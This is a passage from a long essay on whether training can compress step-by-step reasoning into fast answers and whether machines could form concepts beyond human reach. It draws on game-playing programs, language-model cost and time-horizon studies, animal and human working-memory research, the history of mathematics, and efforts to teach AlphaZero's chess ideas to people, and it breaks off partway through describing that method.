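The second step lets some bad reasoning through. The last digit has to be 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a chain that guesses one of these will pass a quarter of the time.

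The writer Gwern described this cycle in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post about models that reason at length before answering. He suggested that much of the point of o1, OpenAI's first such model, was to produce training data for its successors. He was guessing at OpenAI's plans, but other companies have disclosed part of the process. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Nvidia trained a version of its Llama-Nemotron model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4-reasoning's own trial-and-error training then took less than 0.01% of the computation used to train the original model.

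Researchers have also trained models to do without the written steps. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 Small that wrote out its steps when multiplying. They removed a few of the steps at a time and retrained the model after each removal. By the end it could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written work, while training on answers alone failed beyond four digits. The model needed the written steps only to learn the method. Multiplication is in TC0, so the theorems about network depth don't rule this out.

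### Board games with and without search

Board games provide the clearest measurements of amortisation because researchers can turn the step-by-step search on or off. A program for Go or chess usually has a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search that tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. Without the search, the program plays the move the network rates highest after a single pass.

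DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned Go by playing itself. For each move in training, it searched ahead by running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search usually chose a better move than the one its neural network first suggested. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the move the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

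DeepMind measured the result in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten times as often as their opponent. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone. The earlier program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144 with search. Two years later, a single pass through a network could nearly match what had once taken an extensive search. But search still added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, so the network had learned only part of what search could find.

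In 2021, Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about 15 times less search, until the search had shrunk to a single look at the position. At this rate, 100 times more training replaces about 225 times more search. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which also draws on another study, estimates that the same increase in training replaces roughly 1,000 times more search. On both estimates, search per question falls by a larger factor than training grows, but whether this saves money overall depends on how many questions people ask.

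In chess, a model trained on the results of search can play at grandmaster level without searching. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind used Stockfish, a strong chess program that relies on search, to evaluate the possible moves in each position from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since most chess games reach a new position within a couple of dozen moves.

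Its rating against other programs was only about 2,300. When several moves all led to an easy win, it sometimes switched between them and made no progress, because it judged each position afresh and had no plan. So it was very good at judging positions at a glance, but it couldn't always finish a game it was winning.

### What language models can do without writing

Researchers can stop language models from writing a chain of thought before they answer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did this with fairly easy competition mathematics problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when he put meaningless filler text, such as a row of numbers, between the question and the answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

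The filler can't add serial steps, but it gives the model more tokens to compute with in parallel, like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding routes. Opus 4.5 had apparently learned to use some of this extra parallel capacity.

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, puzzles and strategy. The researchers estimated how long each question takes a person, then found the question length at which a model answering without written reasoning is right half the time. For GPT-5.5, that length was just over three minutes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff explain in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the people could use a calculator, pencil and paper. Where the researchers had no human times, they used estimates by another model, Claude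 Opus 4.7.

Across 14 models from 2019 to 2026, the figure doubled about every 373 days, though the 95% interval runs from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, models would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

The researchers also measured difficulty without relying on people. They had o3-mini, a reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest tokens it needed for a correct answer. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could directly answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. If o3-mini has 40 layers and GPT-5.5 has 100 (OpenAI doesn't publish either number), the written reasoning passes through as many as 60,000 layers in sequence, while the direct answer passes through 100. GPT-5.5 can't be repeating all of those steps in sequence, so unless most of them were unnecessary, it must be doing some in parallel, using better methods, or recalling material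 it has seen before.

Written reasoning still helps a great deal. On software tasks where models may use it, the length of task they can complete has doubled about every 182 days, twice as fast as when they must answer in one pass. Ward and colleagues note that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning. Models have also improved at what they can do in one pass, but this accounts for the smaller part of recent progress.

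### How much training saves

Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model it was probably built on to see where the gains of reasoning models come from. Training taught the newer model to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. On hard mathematics problems, the training raised the score by 6 percentage points when the chains stayed short, and longer chains added another 28. Longer chains also accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% of the gain on a mock AIME competition.

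A chart that OpenAI published with o1 shows how the model's AIME score rose with more training and more thinking time. Using 100 times as much computation for answering raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

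His comparison of later models fits this estimate. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. This was a smaller saving than in Hex, where ten times as much training reduced reasoning by a factor of 15. The extra training was still worthwhile because reinforcement learning started so small. If it grew from 1% to 10% of the computation used for the rest of training, total training computation rose by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning makes up half the total, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

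Ord thinks that longer reasoning gives a model more time but doesn't make it more intelligent, so AI developers may be losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. If he is right, models have improved recently largely by thinking for longer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that better performance has come largely with longer reasoning but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on slopes read from a few points, and OpenAI had left the numbers off the original chart's axis. Developers have probably found better training methods since then. In one smaller experiment, changing the algorithm more than doubled the slope. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that the earlier models couldn't do however long they reasoned.

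Epoch AI also gives an example of reasoning that became shorter. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only threefold, because each token had become about three times as expensive. GPT-5.2 did more with each token, which cheaper computing alone would not explain. It might have had better methods or stopped repeating itself, but we can't tell which from the token count.

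### What a line of reasoning costs

Estimates of how quickly prices fall vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. For models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Among all models, it fell roughly half as fast.

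To separate the causes, they looked at models with publicly available weights, which leave less room for profit because anyone can run them, and then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining factor was about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense that includes training on other models' output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar figure, 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

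In a newer Epoch AI report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the price of a given level of performance has fallen faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. In one of their examples, described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an OpenAI model correctly answered 81% of the questions on a doctoral-level science test at the start of 2025, at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question. The fall slows over time, from an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance to 32% a quarter two years later. These rates equal factors of about 75 and 5 a year.

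In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower fall in prices. His index tracks list prices across the market, adjusted for capability, instead of the price of the cheapest model at each level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year. The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of models on sale rose slightly. Buyers got more for their money because new models were more capable, which fits the FrontierMath example.

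A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per completed task. If a new model charges half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Zhu tried to measure the price per task and couldn't. He has withdrawn the per-task result in an earlier version of his paper. He had only one count of the tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume it was the same in earlier months. One of his series is compatible with anything from a 46% yearly fall to a fourfold yearly rise. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it.

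The table shows what these rates would mean for a line of reasoning that costs $10,000 today, if each rate stayed constant:

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu, per token) | $6,000 | $3,600 | about $1,300 |
| 3 times (algorithms only) | $3,333 | $1,111 | $123 |
| 5 times | $2,000 | $400 | $16 |
| 10 times | $1,000 | $100 | $1 |
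| 13 times (Epoch AI) | $769 | $59 | $0.35 |

The first row assumes that the reasoning always takes the same number of tokens. The last row is probably too optimistic over four years, because Epoch AI's own figures show the fall slowing. Even so, work that only a large company would pay for today could cost less than lunch by 2030 at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found.

Meanwhile, the newest reasoning has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, and that about half the progress on one science benchmark came with higher spending. In another essay, Ord notes that over seven years models have grown about 4,000 times larger and now produce about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Redwood Research replies that the tasks have grown longer too. The best models cost roughly 3% as much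 as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and this share hasn't risen. Each new kind of reasoning thus seems to start out expensive, though still much cheaper than human work, and to become very cheap within a few years.

### When a cheap step adds understanding

If the same chain of thought costs $1 instead of $10,000, a company can run it 10,000 times as often. It can check more answers and try more approaches, but the lower price adds no new ideas to any single chain. A fall in price from chips or competition is therefore a gain in speed in the broad sense.

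Amortisation can also extend what a model is able to work out, because a step that takes almost no computation can serve as a unit in a longer chain of reasoning. Suppose an argument needs ten results, and deriving each one takes 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% reliable. The chance of getting all ten right is about 1 in 22,000. If training turns each derivation into a single step that is 99% reliable, the chance rises to about 90%. The model can then attempt arguments that used to fail partway through. People gain something similar when they group ideas into chunks.

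New levels of abstraction may begin this way. Someone who struggles to find the last digit of 7^2026 has no attention left for other questions. Once they easily see that the last digits repeat in a cycle, they can treat the cycle's length as an object and ask how it depends on the number being multiplied. The last digits of powers of 7 repeat every 4 steps, those of 9 repeat every 2, and those of 5 never change. Comparing these cycles leads to the idea of a group, which also covers the cups and the rotations in the earlier experiments. The concept of a group isn't about any particular number, and a faster way of multiplying would not have produced it.

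But a step that takes little compute doesn't necessarily lead to anything new. Pocket calculators made square roots quick to compute but didn't produce a new theory of numbers. Training pushes a model to combine such steps into something new only if the next problems are hard enough to require it. This is why the sixth step matters most in the example of one round of training. If developers keep using the same kind of problem, the model will get faster at finding last digits but won't need to use groups.

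The measurements of language models each show only part of the process. Models become able to answer harder questions in one pass, and they need fewer tokens to reach the same scores. We would expect both results if models were forming new concepts, but also if they were combining familiar steps more efficiently.

### Telling a concept from a memorised answer

A sceptic can object that a fast answer may be a memorised shortcut. Ward and colleagues say that some of their questions test recall of facts, so their three-minute figure is an imperfect measure of reasoning. A model might also have seen the same question or a close variant in training, in which case it would appear to do minutes of reasoning while doing almost none.

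Powers of 2 are a good test of whether a model understands the shortcut for finding a power's last digit. A model may have learned to divide the exponent by 4 and use the remainder as the new exponent without knowing why this works. For 7^2028, the remainder is 0, and 7^0 is 1, which is the correct last digit. For 2^2028, the rule also gives 1, but no positive power of 2 ends in 1. The last digits repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, so the answer is 6. A model that understands the cycle will see that 1 isn't in it. Questions where the shortcut fails therefore reveal more about a model's understanding than many more questions where it works.

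New questions help for a similar reason, provided they stay out of the training data. Redwood Research has kept its datasets private and shares them only on request. Zhu looked for signs of leaked questions in ten older benchmarks that his capability scale depends on. He could apply one of his tests to nine of them, and six seemed to work differently for models released in different years. Leaks could cause this, though models from different years differ in other ways too. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated distances between them. Under two of his three statistical methods, prices then appeared to fall about half as fast. Some of the apparent fall in the price of reasoning may therefore come from models having been trained on the questions.

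Training on another model's reasoning raises the same worry. Epoch AI observes that heavily distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones, seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Such a model may have copied a larger model's steps on familiar problems without learning what it needs to solve unfamiliar ones. It would then pass the test of predicting ordinary new cases but fail the one for transfer.

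A language model can write a good textbook explanation of an answer it reached some other way, so asking it to explain its answer is less helpful than it sounds. The explanation is better evidence if it leads to correct predictions about cases that textbooks don't discuss.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the internal workings of the chess network of Leela, a program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. They chose positions with one clearly best line of play, and from the network's intermediate results they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When they disturbed the results linked to that future move, the network played worse. In those positions it was apparently looking ahead within a single pass. A strong player who did the same would seem to see the move at once, but part of that apparent insight would be a very fast derivation.

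A model can derive answers quickly or memorise them without having a higher concept. The most convincing evidence that it has one would be that it answers quickly, stays accurate as problems get longer, notices when its usual method fails and uses the idea in another field. Ruoss's chess network meets the first condition, and the four-layer models that learned to add remainders met the first two on lists of up to 128 elements. No study has yet reported all four for an idea that a model found through its own reasoning.

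### Problems that stay expensive

Amortisation depends on later problems resembling earlier ones, so that training on past solutions can shorten the search for new ones. A network could learn the combinations of a million locks, but this would not help it open the next lock, because the combinations have nothing in common.

Some serial problems are hard to compress even though every instance follows the same rule. A model that has perfectly learned the rule for repeated squaring must still, as far as anyone knows, do every squaring for each new starting number. Experiments with A5 by He and colleagues suggest a similar limit, since their small transformers needed either more layers or written steps for longer lists. Epoch AI expects many of the harder tasks to need more steps, and finds little sign that reinforcement learning moves those steps into a single forward pass.

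Cheaper computing also doesn't necessarily solve these problems faster. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a billion squarings in a row cost a tenth as much, but they take as long as before unless each squaring becomes faster.

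## Evidence from animal brains, human memory and the history of ideas

Training lets a network reason with less computation, but it's hard to tell whether it also adds levels of abstraction. The evolution of brains clearly did add them. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, and only humans do algebra. If we knew what made the difference, we could ask whether a machine might have more of it.

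### Kurzweil on the neocortex

In *How to Make a Mind* (2013), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. It represents each pattern it recognises with a symbol, then uses that symbol as one element of a larger pattern, as a reader combines strokes into letters and letters into words. Kurzweil estimates that people have about 300 million recognisers, the most that fit in a human skull. A machine could have billions or trillions. His account implies that extra neocortex gave humans more levels than other mammals, and that machines could add still more.

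Neuroscience supports parts of this. The visual system does work in stages, with early areas responding to edges and later ones to faces, though monkeys have these stages too. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, report that most regions of the cortex are larger in humans than in other primates. Even the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning, seems to differ from a chimpanzee's mainly in size. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and humans, also finds a continuum, but it links the growth of the frontmost part in humans to more abstract processing, such as connecting events that are far apart in time. This finding comes closest to direct support for Kurzweil, although a comparison between species can't show that the growth caused the abstraction.

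Other findings fit his account badly. He says that only mammals think hierarchically, but crows and their relatives, which have no layered neocortex, learn hierarchical patterns at least as well as macaques do. Size alone can't be the explanation either, because a 2014 count found about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, roughly twice the human number. Manrique, Read and Walker (2024), in *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory*, add that human working memory keeps improving through adolescence, although the brain reaches its full size in childhood. The way neurons connect must therefore matter as well as how many there are.

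We also can't infer much about the number of levels from the number of recognisers. If every recogniser combined ten from the level below and shared none of them with its neighbours, 10,000 times as many recognisers would add only four levels. If recognisers can share parts, as mathematical definitions do, 300 million are already enough for a hierarchy far taller than anything in mathematics.

### What separates people from other primates

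Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, say that the difference between human minds and others remains poorly understood. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute it to information capacity, meaning how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They argue that people inherit a greater capacity and don't need a special instinct for language, tools or social life. Their most useful evidence comes from tasks with arbitrary objects and sequences, where no such instinct would help:

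| Task | Animals | People |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd object out of three, with 90% accuracy | 2,208 trials (chimpanzees), 3,508 (monkeys) | 203 trials (ages 3 to 5), 96 (age 6) |
| Learning to tell sequences apart, with 90% accuracy | 400 trials (macaques) | 30 trials |
| Repeating a sequence of positions better than chance | 3 or 4 items (baboons) | up to 6 items |

Capacity might also explain which parts of language apes find hard. Researchers gave a bonobo and a human child similar language training from the age of three months. The bonobo could use word order to distinguish a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water. But he had trouble when asked to give someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes, which required him to remember more things at once.

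Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that human and animal minds differ in kind. Animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but Penn and colleagues argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. A preschool child does this when she sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

Animals pass some tests that seem to require abstraction. In one, the animal sees a set of icons that are either all alike or all different, and has to choose a new set of the same type. Two baboons and two people learned to do this with 16 icons in each set. When the researchers cut the first set to two icons, the people still did well, but the baboons did no better than chance when the two icons were different.

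Penn and colleagues think the baboons were judging how varied each set looked. On a standard measure of variety, 16 different icons score 4 bits, two different icons score 1 bit, and identical icons score 0. Sets that score 4 and 0 are easy to tell apart, while sets that score 1 and 0 are harder. A baboon could therefore pass the original test without any concept of sameness, much as a language model can answer correctly by following a rule it doesn't understand.

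Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, says that most of the published replies to Penn and colleagues disagreed with them, and that several cited flexible reasoning in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might do better at this kind of thinking if they had the experiences that prepare children for it.

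Children start out rather like the baboons. In a study that Manrique and colleagues describe, most of the four- and five-year-olds passed a similar test by judging variety, and only six-year-olds reliably used the concepts of same and different. Greater capacity could explain the change, but children also learn many words in those years. Chimpanzees that have learned a token for "same" get better at comparing relations, because the token turns a relation into an object they can think about. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) asks whether such external symbols could account for the whole gap between humans and animals.

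The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and Cantlon and Piantadosi believe that a difference in degree can produce a difference in kind. The capacity view better explains why animals are slow to learn even simple, arbitrary tasks. But nobody has increased an animal's capacity and seen a new kind of reasoning appear, and Cantlon and Piantadosi say that experiments on cause and effect still need to be done. If they are right, a machine might gain new kinds of thought from more capacity alone. On Penn and colleagues' view, it would need a new way of representing relations, which more hardware might not provide.

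### How more memory could create a new ability

An animal has to remember at least four items to notice that the sequence ABAB repeats. This example, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition*, shows how a small gain in memory can let an animal notice a new kind of pattern. A faster brain would not help if it could still hold only three items, which may be one reason to expect that Vinge's sped-up dog would never learn algebra.

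Read (2008), in *Working Memory*, makes a similar argument about recursion, in which a procedure operates on its own earlier result. Read estimates that chimpanzees can hold two or at most three things in working memory, the small store of information a mind is using at the moment, and argues that this is too few for recursion. Manrique and colleagues put the minimum for recursion at three.

Family relations show why the third item could matter. Suppose Ann's mother is Beth, and Beth's mother is Carol. A mind that can hold only two people at a time can go from Ann to Beth, but it has to forget Ann to go on to Carol, so it can't notice how Ann and Carol are related. A mind that can hold all three can form the concept of a grandmother. It can then treat "grandmother" as one unit and build on it, so one extra place in memory allows an open-ended series of new concepts.

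Much of Read's evidence comes from watching chimpanzees crack nuts. At Bossou in Guinea, they put a nut on a loose stone and hit it with another stone, so they have to manage three objects. Of 29 chimpanzees aged three or over, seven never learned, even though they could watch others. One seven-year-old put the nut on the stone and then hit it with her hand or foot. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, chimpanzees use roots and rocks in the ground as anvils, so they have only two objects to manage, and all of them learn.

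Read also argues that a chimpanzee in a memory experiment may have remembered fewer than the five numbers she was tested on. The numbers appeared on a screen, and she had to touch them in order. As soon as she touched the first, white squares covered the rest. She was right about 65% of the time. But she only had to remember three of them, because she could see the first number when she touched it and the last was the only one left. If she remembered two of those three and guessed once, she would be right half the time.

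Read's estimate is open to question. Another chimpanzee learned to recall the positions of nine numbers after seeing them for about a fifth of a second. Read says this animal probably used something like photographic memory, so the result doesn't measure working memory. Training can also change what animals do. Untrained capuchin monkeys sort objects only into simple groups, but after four years of training with rewards, some could sort them hierarchically.

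Even if Read is right, his argument doesn't show that a machine with more working memory would gain another ability as important as recursion. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a theorem that adding memory to a computer lets it solve more problems, however much memory it already has. But paper counts as memory in this theorem, and people can already use as much paper as they like. Paper wouldn't help a chimpanzee in the same way, because it can't follow the procedures that make notes useful. The step from two items in working memory to three may therefore have been a threshold with no comparable one above it.

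### How much people can hold in mind

Human working memory is also small. Manrique and colleagues put its basic capacity at about four items, or about seven when people use tricks such as silently repeating them.

In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues measured how many interacting variables people can consider together. They showed bar charts to 30 adults who were used to interpreting data, and asked them to complete written descriptions of the charts. In an interaction between two variables, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. Icing could change how much the flavour matters, which makes three variables, and fat content could change the effect of the icing, which makes four. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing.

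Nested thoughts have a similar limit. In 1998 Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall told students short stories and asked questions such as what one character thought another believed about a third. The students were wrong about 60% of the time with five nested mental states, but far less often with four or fewer. They had much less trouble with chains of up to six events in which each caused the next. A chain is easier because you can forget the earlier events as you go, whereas you need to keep every layer of a nested thought in mind.

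### Chunks and what they leave out

Experts get around these limits by learning chunks. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In positions from real games with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were in random places, the master's advantage disappeared. Later experiments found that masters do remember random positions slightly better.

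The master could remember more because he saw familiar groups, such as a castled king with its pawns, while the beginner saw separate pieces. Simon later estimated that a master knows around 50,000 such patterns. Knowing them lets a player with ordinary working memory think about far more of the board at once.

Penn and colleagues note that chunking a relation, or treating it as one unit, makes it easier to handle but hides its structure. For example, a driver can compare the speeds of two cars without thinking about what speed is. But to work out how speed changes if the distance doubles and the time halves, the driver has to go back to thinking of speed as distance divided by time.

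Halford and colleagues chose interactions because they are hard to break into chunks, like the effects of the hundred genes in the earlier example. Someone with a pencil could still go through the 32 combinations of five two-valued variables and predict each result. They would pass the test of predicting new cases but might not see why the results came out as they did, while a machine that could consider all five variables together might see why.

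### Sotala on better expertise

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) argues that expertise depends on mental representations, which guide what an expert notices, expects and does. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows how to respond. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter imagines the results of different actions, and good representations make this mental simulation more accurate.

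Sotala thinks AI systems could improve on both parts by finding patterns in more data than a person could study and by running larger simulations. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six changes from one state to the next. A machine could include thousands of variables, follow several lines of inquiry at once and correct its model whenever a prediction failed.

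One of Klein's examples shows that more variables aren't always necessary. A professor considered inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less knowledgeable experts named only inflation and unemployment, and didn't simulate anything. The professor's advantage came mostly from knowing how the variables affected each other. He still expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close factories. Adding that one factor could have improved his model a good deal.

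Sotala describes similar evidence from forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, though at least some of the best spent only a few hours a day on forecasting. So a machine might get much better results from somewhat better representations.

This is a good argument that machines could become better experts than people, but a weaker one that they would have higher concepts, since a simulation can be very large without containing any new concepts. Better representations also depend on feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may never know, and a machine doing the analysts' job would have the same problem. Some events are also too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.

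### Levels that came from culture

People added most of the levels of abstraction in mathematics far too quickly for evolution to have changed their brains. Coolidge and Wynn (2005), in *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*, propose that a mutation improved human working memory 60,000 to 130,000 years ago. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that the signs people made in Central Europe more than 40,000 years ago could carry about as much information as the earliest forerunner of Mesopotamian cuneiform. If this is right, people had much of the necessary capacity tens of thousands of years before they had algebra.

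Mathematicians developed modern algebraic notation in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Newton and Leibniz invented calculus in the late seventeenth. In 1945 Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded category theory, which added several levels at once:

- A category is a whole system of mathematical objects and the maps between them.
- A functor translates one category into another.
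- A natural transformation turns one functor into another.

Mac Lane said that he and Samuel Eilenberg had defined categories in order to define functors, and functors in order to define natural transformations. The two men had the same kind of brain as people who had no written numbers.

Ideas that once troubled experts can also become easy. In 1758 the English mathematician Francis Maseres still wanted to remove negative numbers from most of algebra. Schools now teach them to eleven-year-olds.

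Some researchers argue that human abilities come largely from shared knowledge. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human brilliance depends on communities that share information across generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) likewise credits this sharing more than innate brainpower. Penn and colleagues quote psychologists who go further, claiming that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes.

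Brains still matter, because other apes don't acquire human culture even when people raise and teach them. After more than four years of language training, apes still average only about 1.6 words at a time, like a two-year-old child. The simplest explanation is that people need a certain kind of brain to learn from a culture, and the culture then supplies the levels of abstraction. If so, a machine might reach higher levels by learning from better ideas, without anything like a larger neocortex. People might be able to learn those ideas too.

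### Whether a lifetime is long enough

The earlier estimate of twenty new levels in a forty-year career assumed two years for each, but schooling suggests a slower pace. Many students start arithmetic at five, algebra at about twelve and calculus at about seventeen. The few who study category theory usually do so in their twenties. At about five years a level, a person could learn only about ten more levels before old age.

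But the time needed to reach a level isn't fixed. School pupils now learn calculus in a year or two, though mathematicians took many centuries to invent it. Teachers can use better notation, leave out false starts and choose clearer examples. Pupils also spend some of their years in school learning more about the same level rather than reaching the next one.

Knowledge nevertheless seems to be getting harder to master. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2010 that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major contributions had risen by about six years over the twentieth century. They may have had more to learn first, though we can't tell from this whether the extra knowledge was more abstract. The mathematical proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. Very few people,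 if any, have followed all of it. A team can divide up work like this, but then it might be that no member understands the whole.

Machines would have an advantage even if they learned no more efficiently than people. Kurzweil expects any hierarchical system, biological or digital, to learn only one or two levels at a time. But once one digital system has learned something, others can copy it, while every child has to start again with counting. Over many generations, copying could create a practical gap between machines and people without any special kind of machine brain.

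### Extrapolating from chimpanzees to machines

One could argue that if a modest change in the brain took us from chimpanzees to humans, a much larger change could take machines as far beyond us. Sotala cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so intelligence didn't need exponentially more hardware for each small gain. Yudkowsky also argues that better algorithms must have played a part, since evolution can increase brain size fairly easily and would have produced humans sooner if size were enough.

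Comparing chimpanzees with humans gives us only two points, and many curves pass through two points. Intelligence might keep rising with capacity, rise more slowly from here, or make one jump when a species becomes able to use recursion and culture. The two species also differ in brain size, wiring, memory and language, so we don't know which difference to extrapolate.

The jump may not be as sudden as it looks. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap seems sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. If we could test *Homo erectus* and the other species in between, we might see gradual progress, and we would have several points to compare instead of two.

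Other animals give some evidence about the lower part of the curve. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* notes that elephants, whales and certain birds independently evolved abilities very similar to those of apes, with quite different brains. So there seems to be more than one way to build a mind at that level. Human-type intelligence, however, appeared late and only once. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* questions how unusual it is, but no other living species has gone from ape-like intelligence to mathematics.

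Machines also have different limits from brains. *Evolution of the human brain* explains that wiring and signal delays limit what a brain can process. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that people look highly intelligent beside other animals, but might not on a scale that runs up to what is physically possible. Intelligence could therefore go far beyond ours, but this doesn't establish whether it would involve higher concepts or only faster and larger versions of what people do.

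The measured limits of human memory are better evidence than the comparison with chimpanzees because they don't require extrapolation. People can't consider five interacting variables at once and have to work through them in steps. A machine that could consider them all at once would immediately see some things that people have to derive. To show that it also had higher levels of abstraction, the machine would have to use what it saw to form concepts that people couldn't reach even with chunking, paper and good teaching.

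## What people have been able to learn from systems that outperform them

One way to test whether a machine's idea is beyond human understanding is to try to teach it to experts, then give them new problems that require it. If they do better than before, people can understand the idea and the machine only found it first. If they can confirm that the machine is right but can't explain its idea or use it elsewhere, that is some evidence that the idea is beyond them, unless the teaching was poor.

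Researchers have deliberately tested in chess whether people can learn from systems that outperform them. A similar test came about in Go when professionals began studying programs that could beat them. In mathematics this has barely begun, because AI systems only started producing claimed solutions to the most famous open problems in 2026.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activations. People and the program therefore share a good deal of chess knowledge.

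Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that they don't share. They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The method then went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers recorded the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and some worse lines it had considered.
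2. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal results that separated the preferred line from the worse ones at every move. Suppose one internal number tracked how freely White's pieces could move. If it was always higher in the preferred line, that number would be a candidate concept. Real candidates could combine many of the 16,384 numbers in a layer, though the method favoured simple combinations.
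3. They collected other positions in which the same pattern set AlphaZero's plan apart from a worse one. These became puzzles for teaching the concept.
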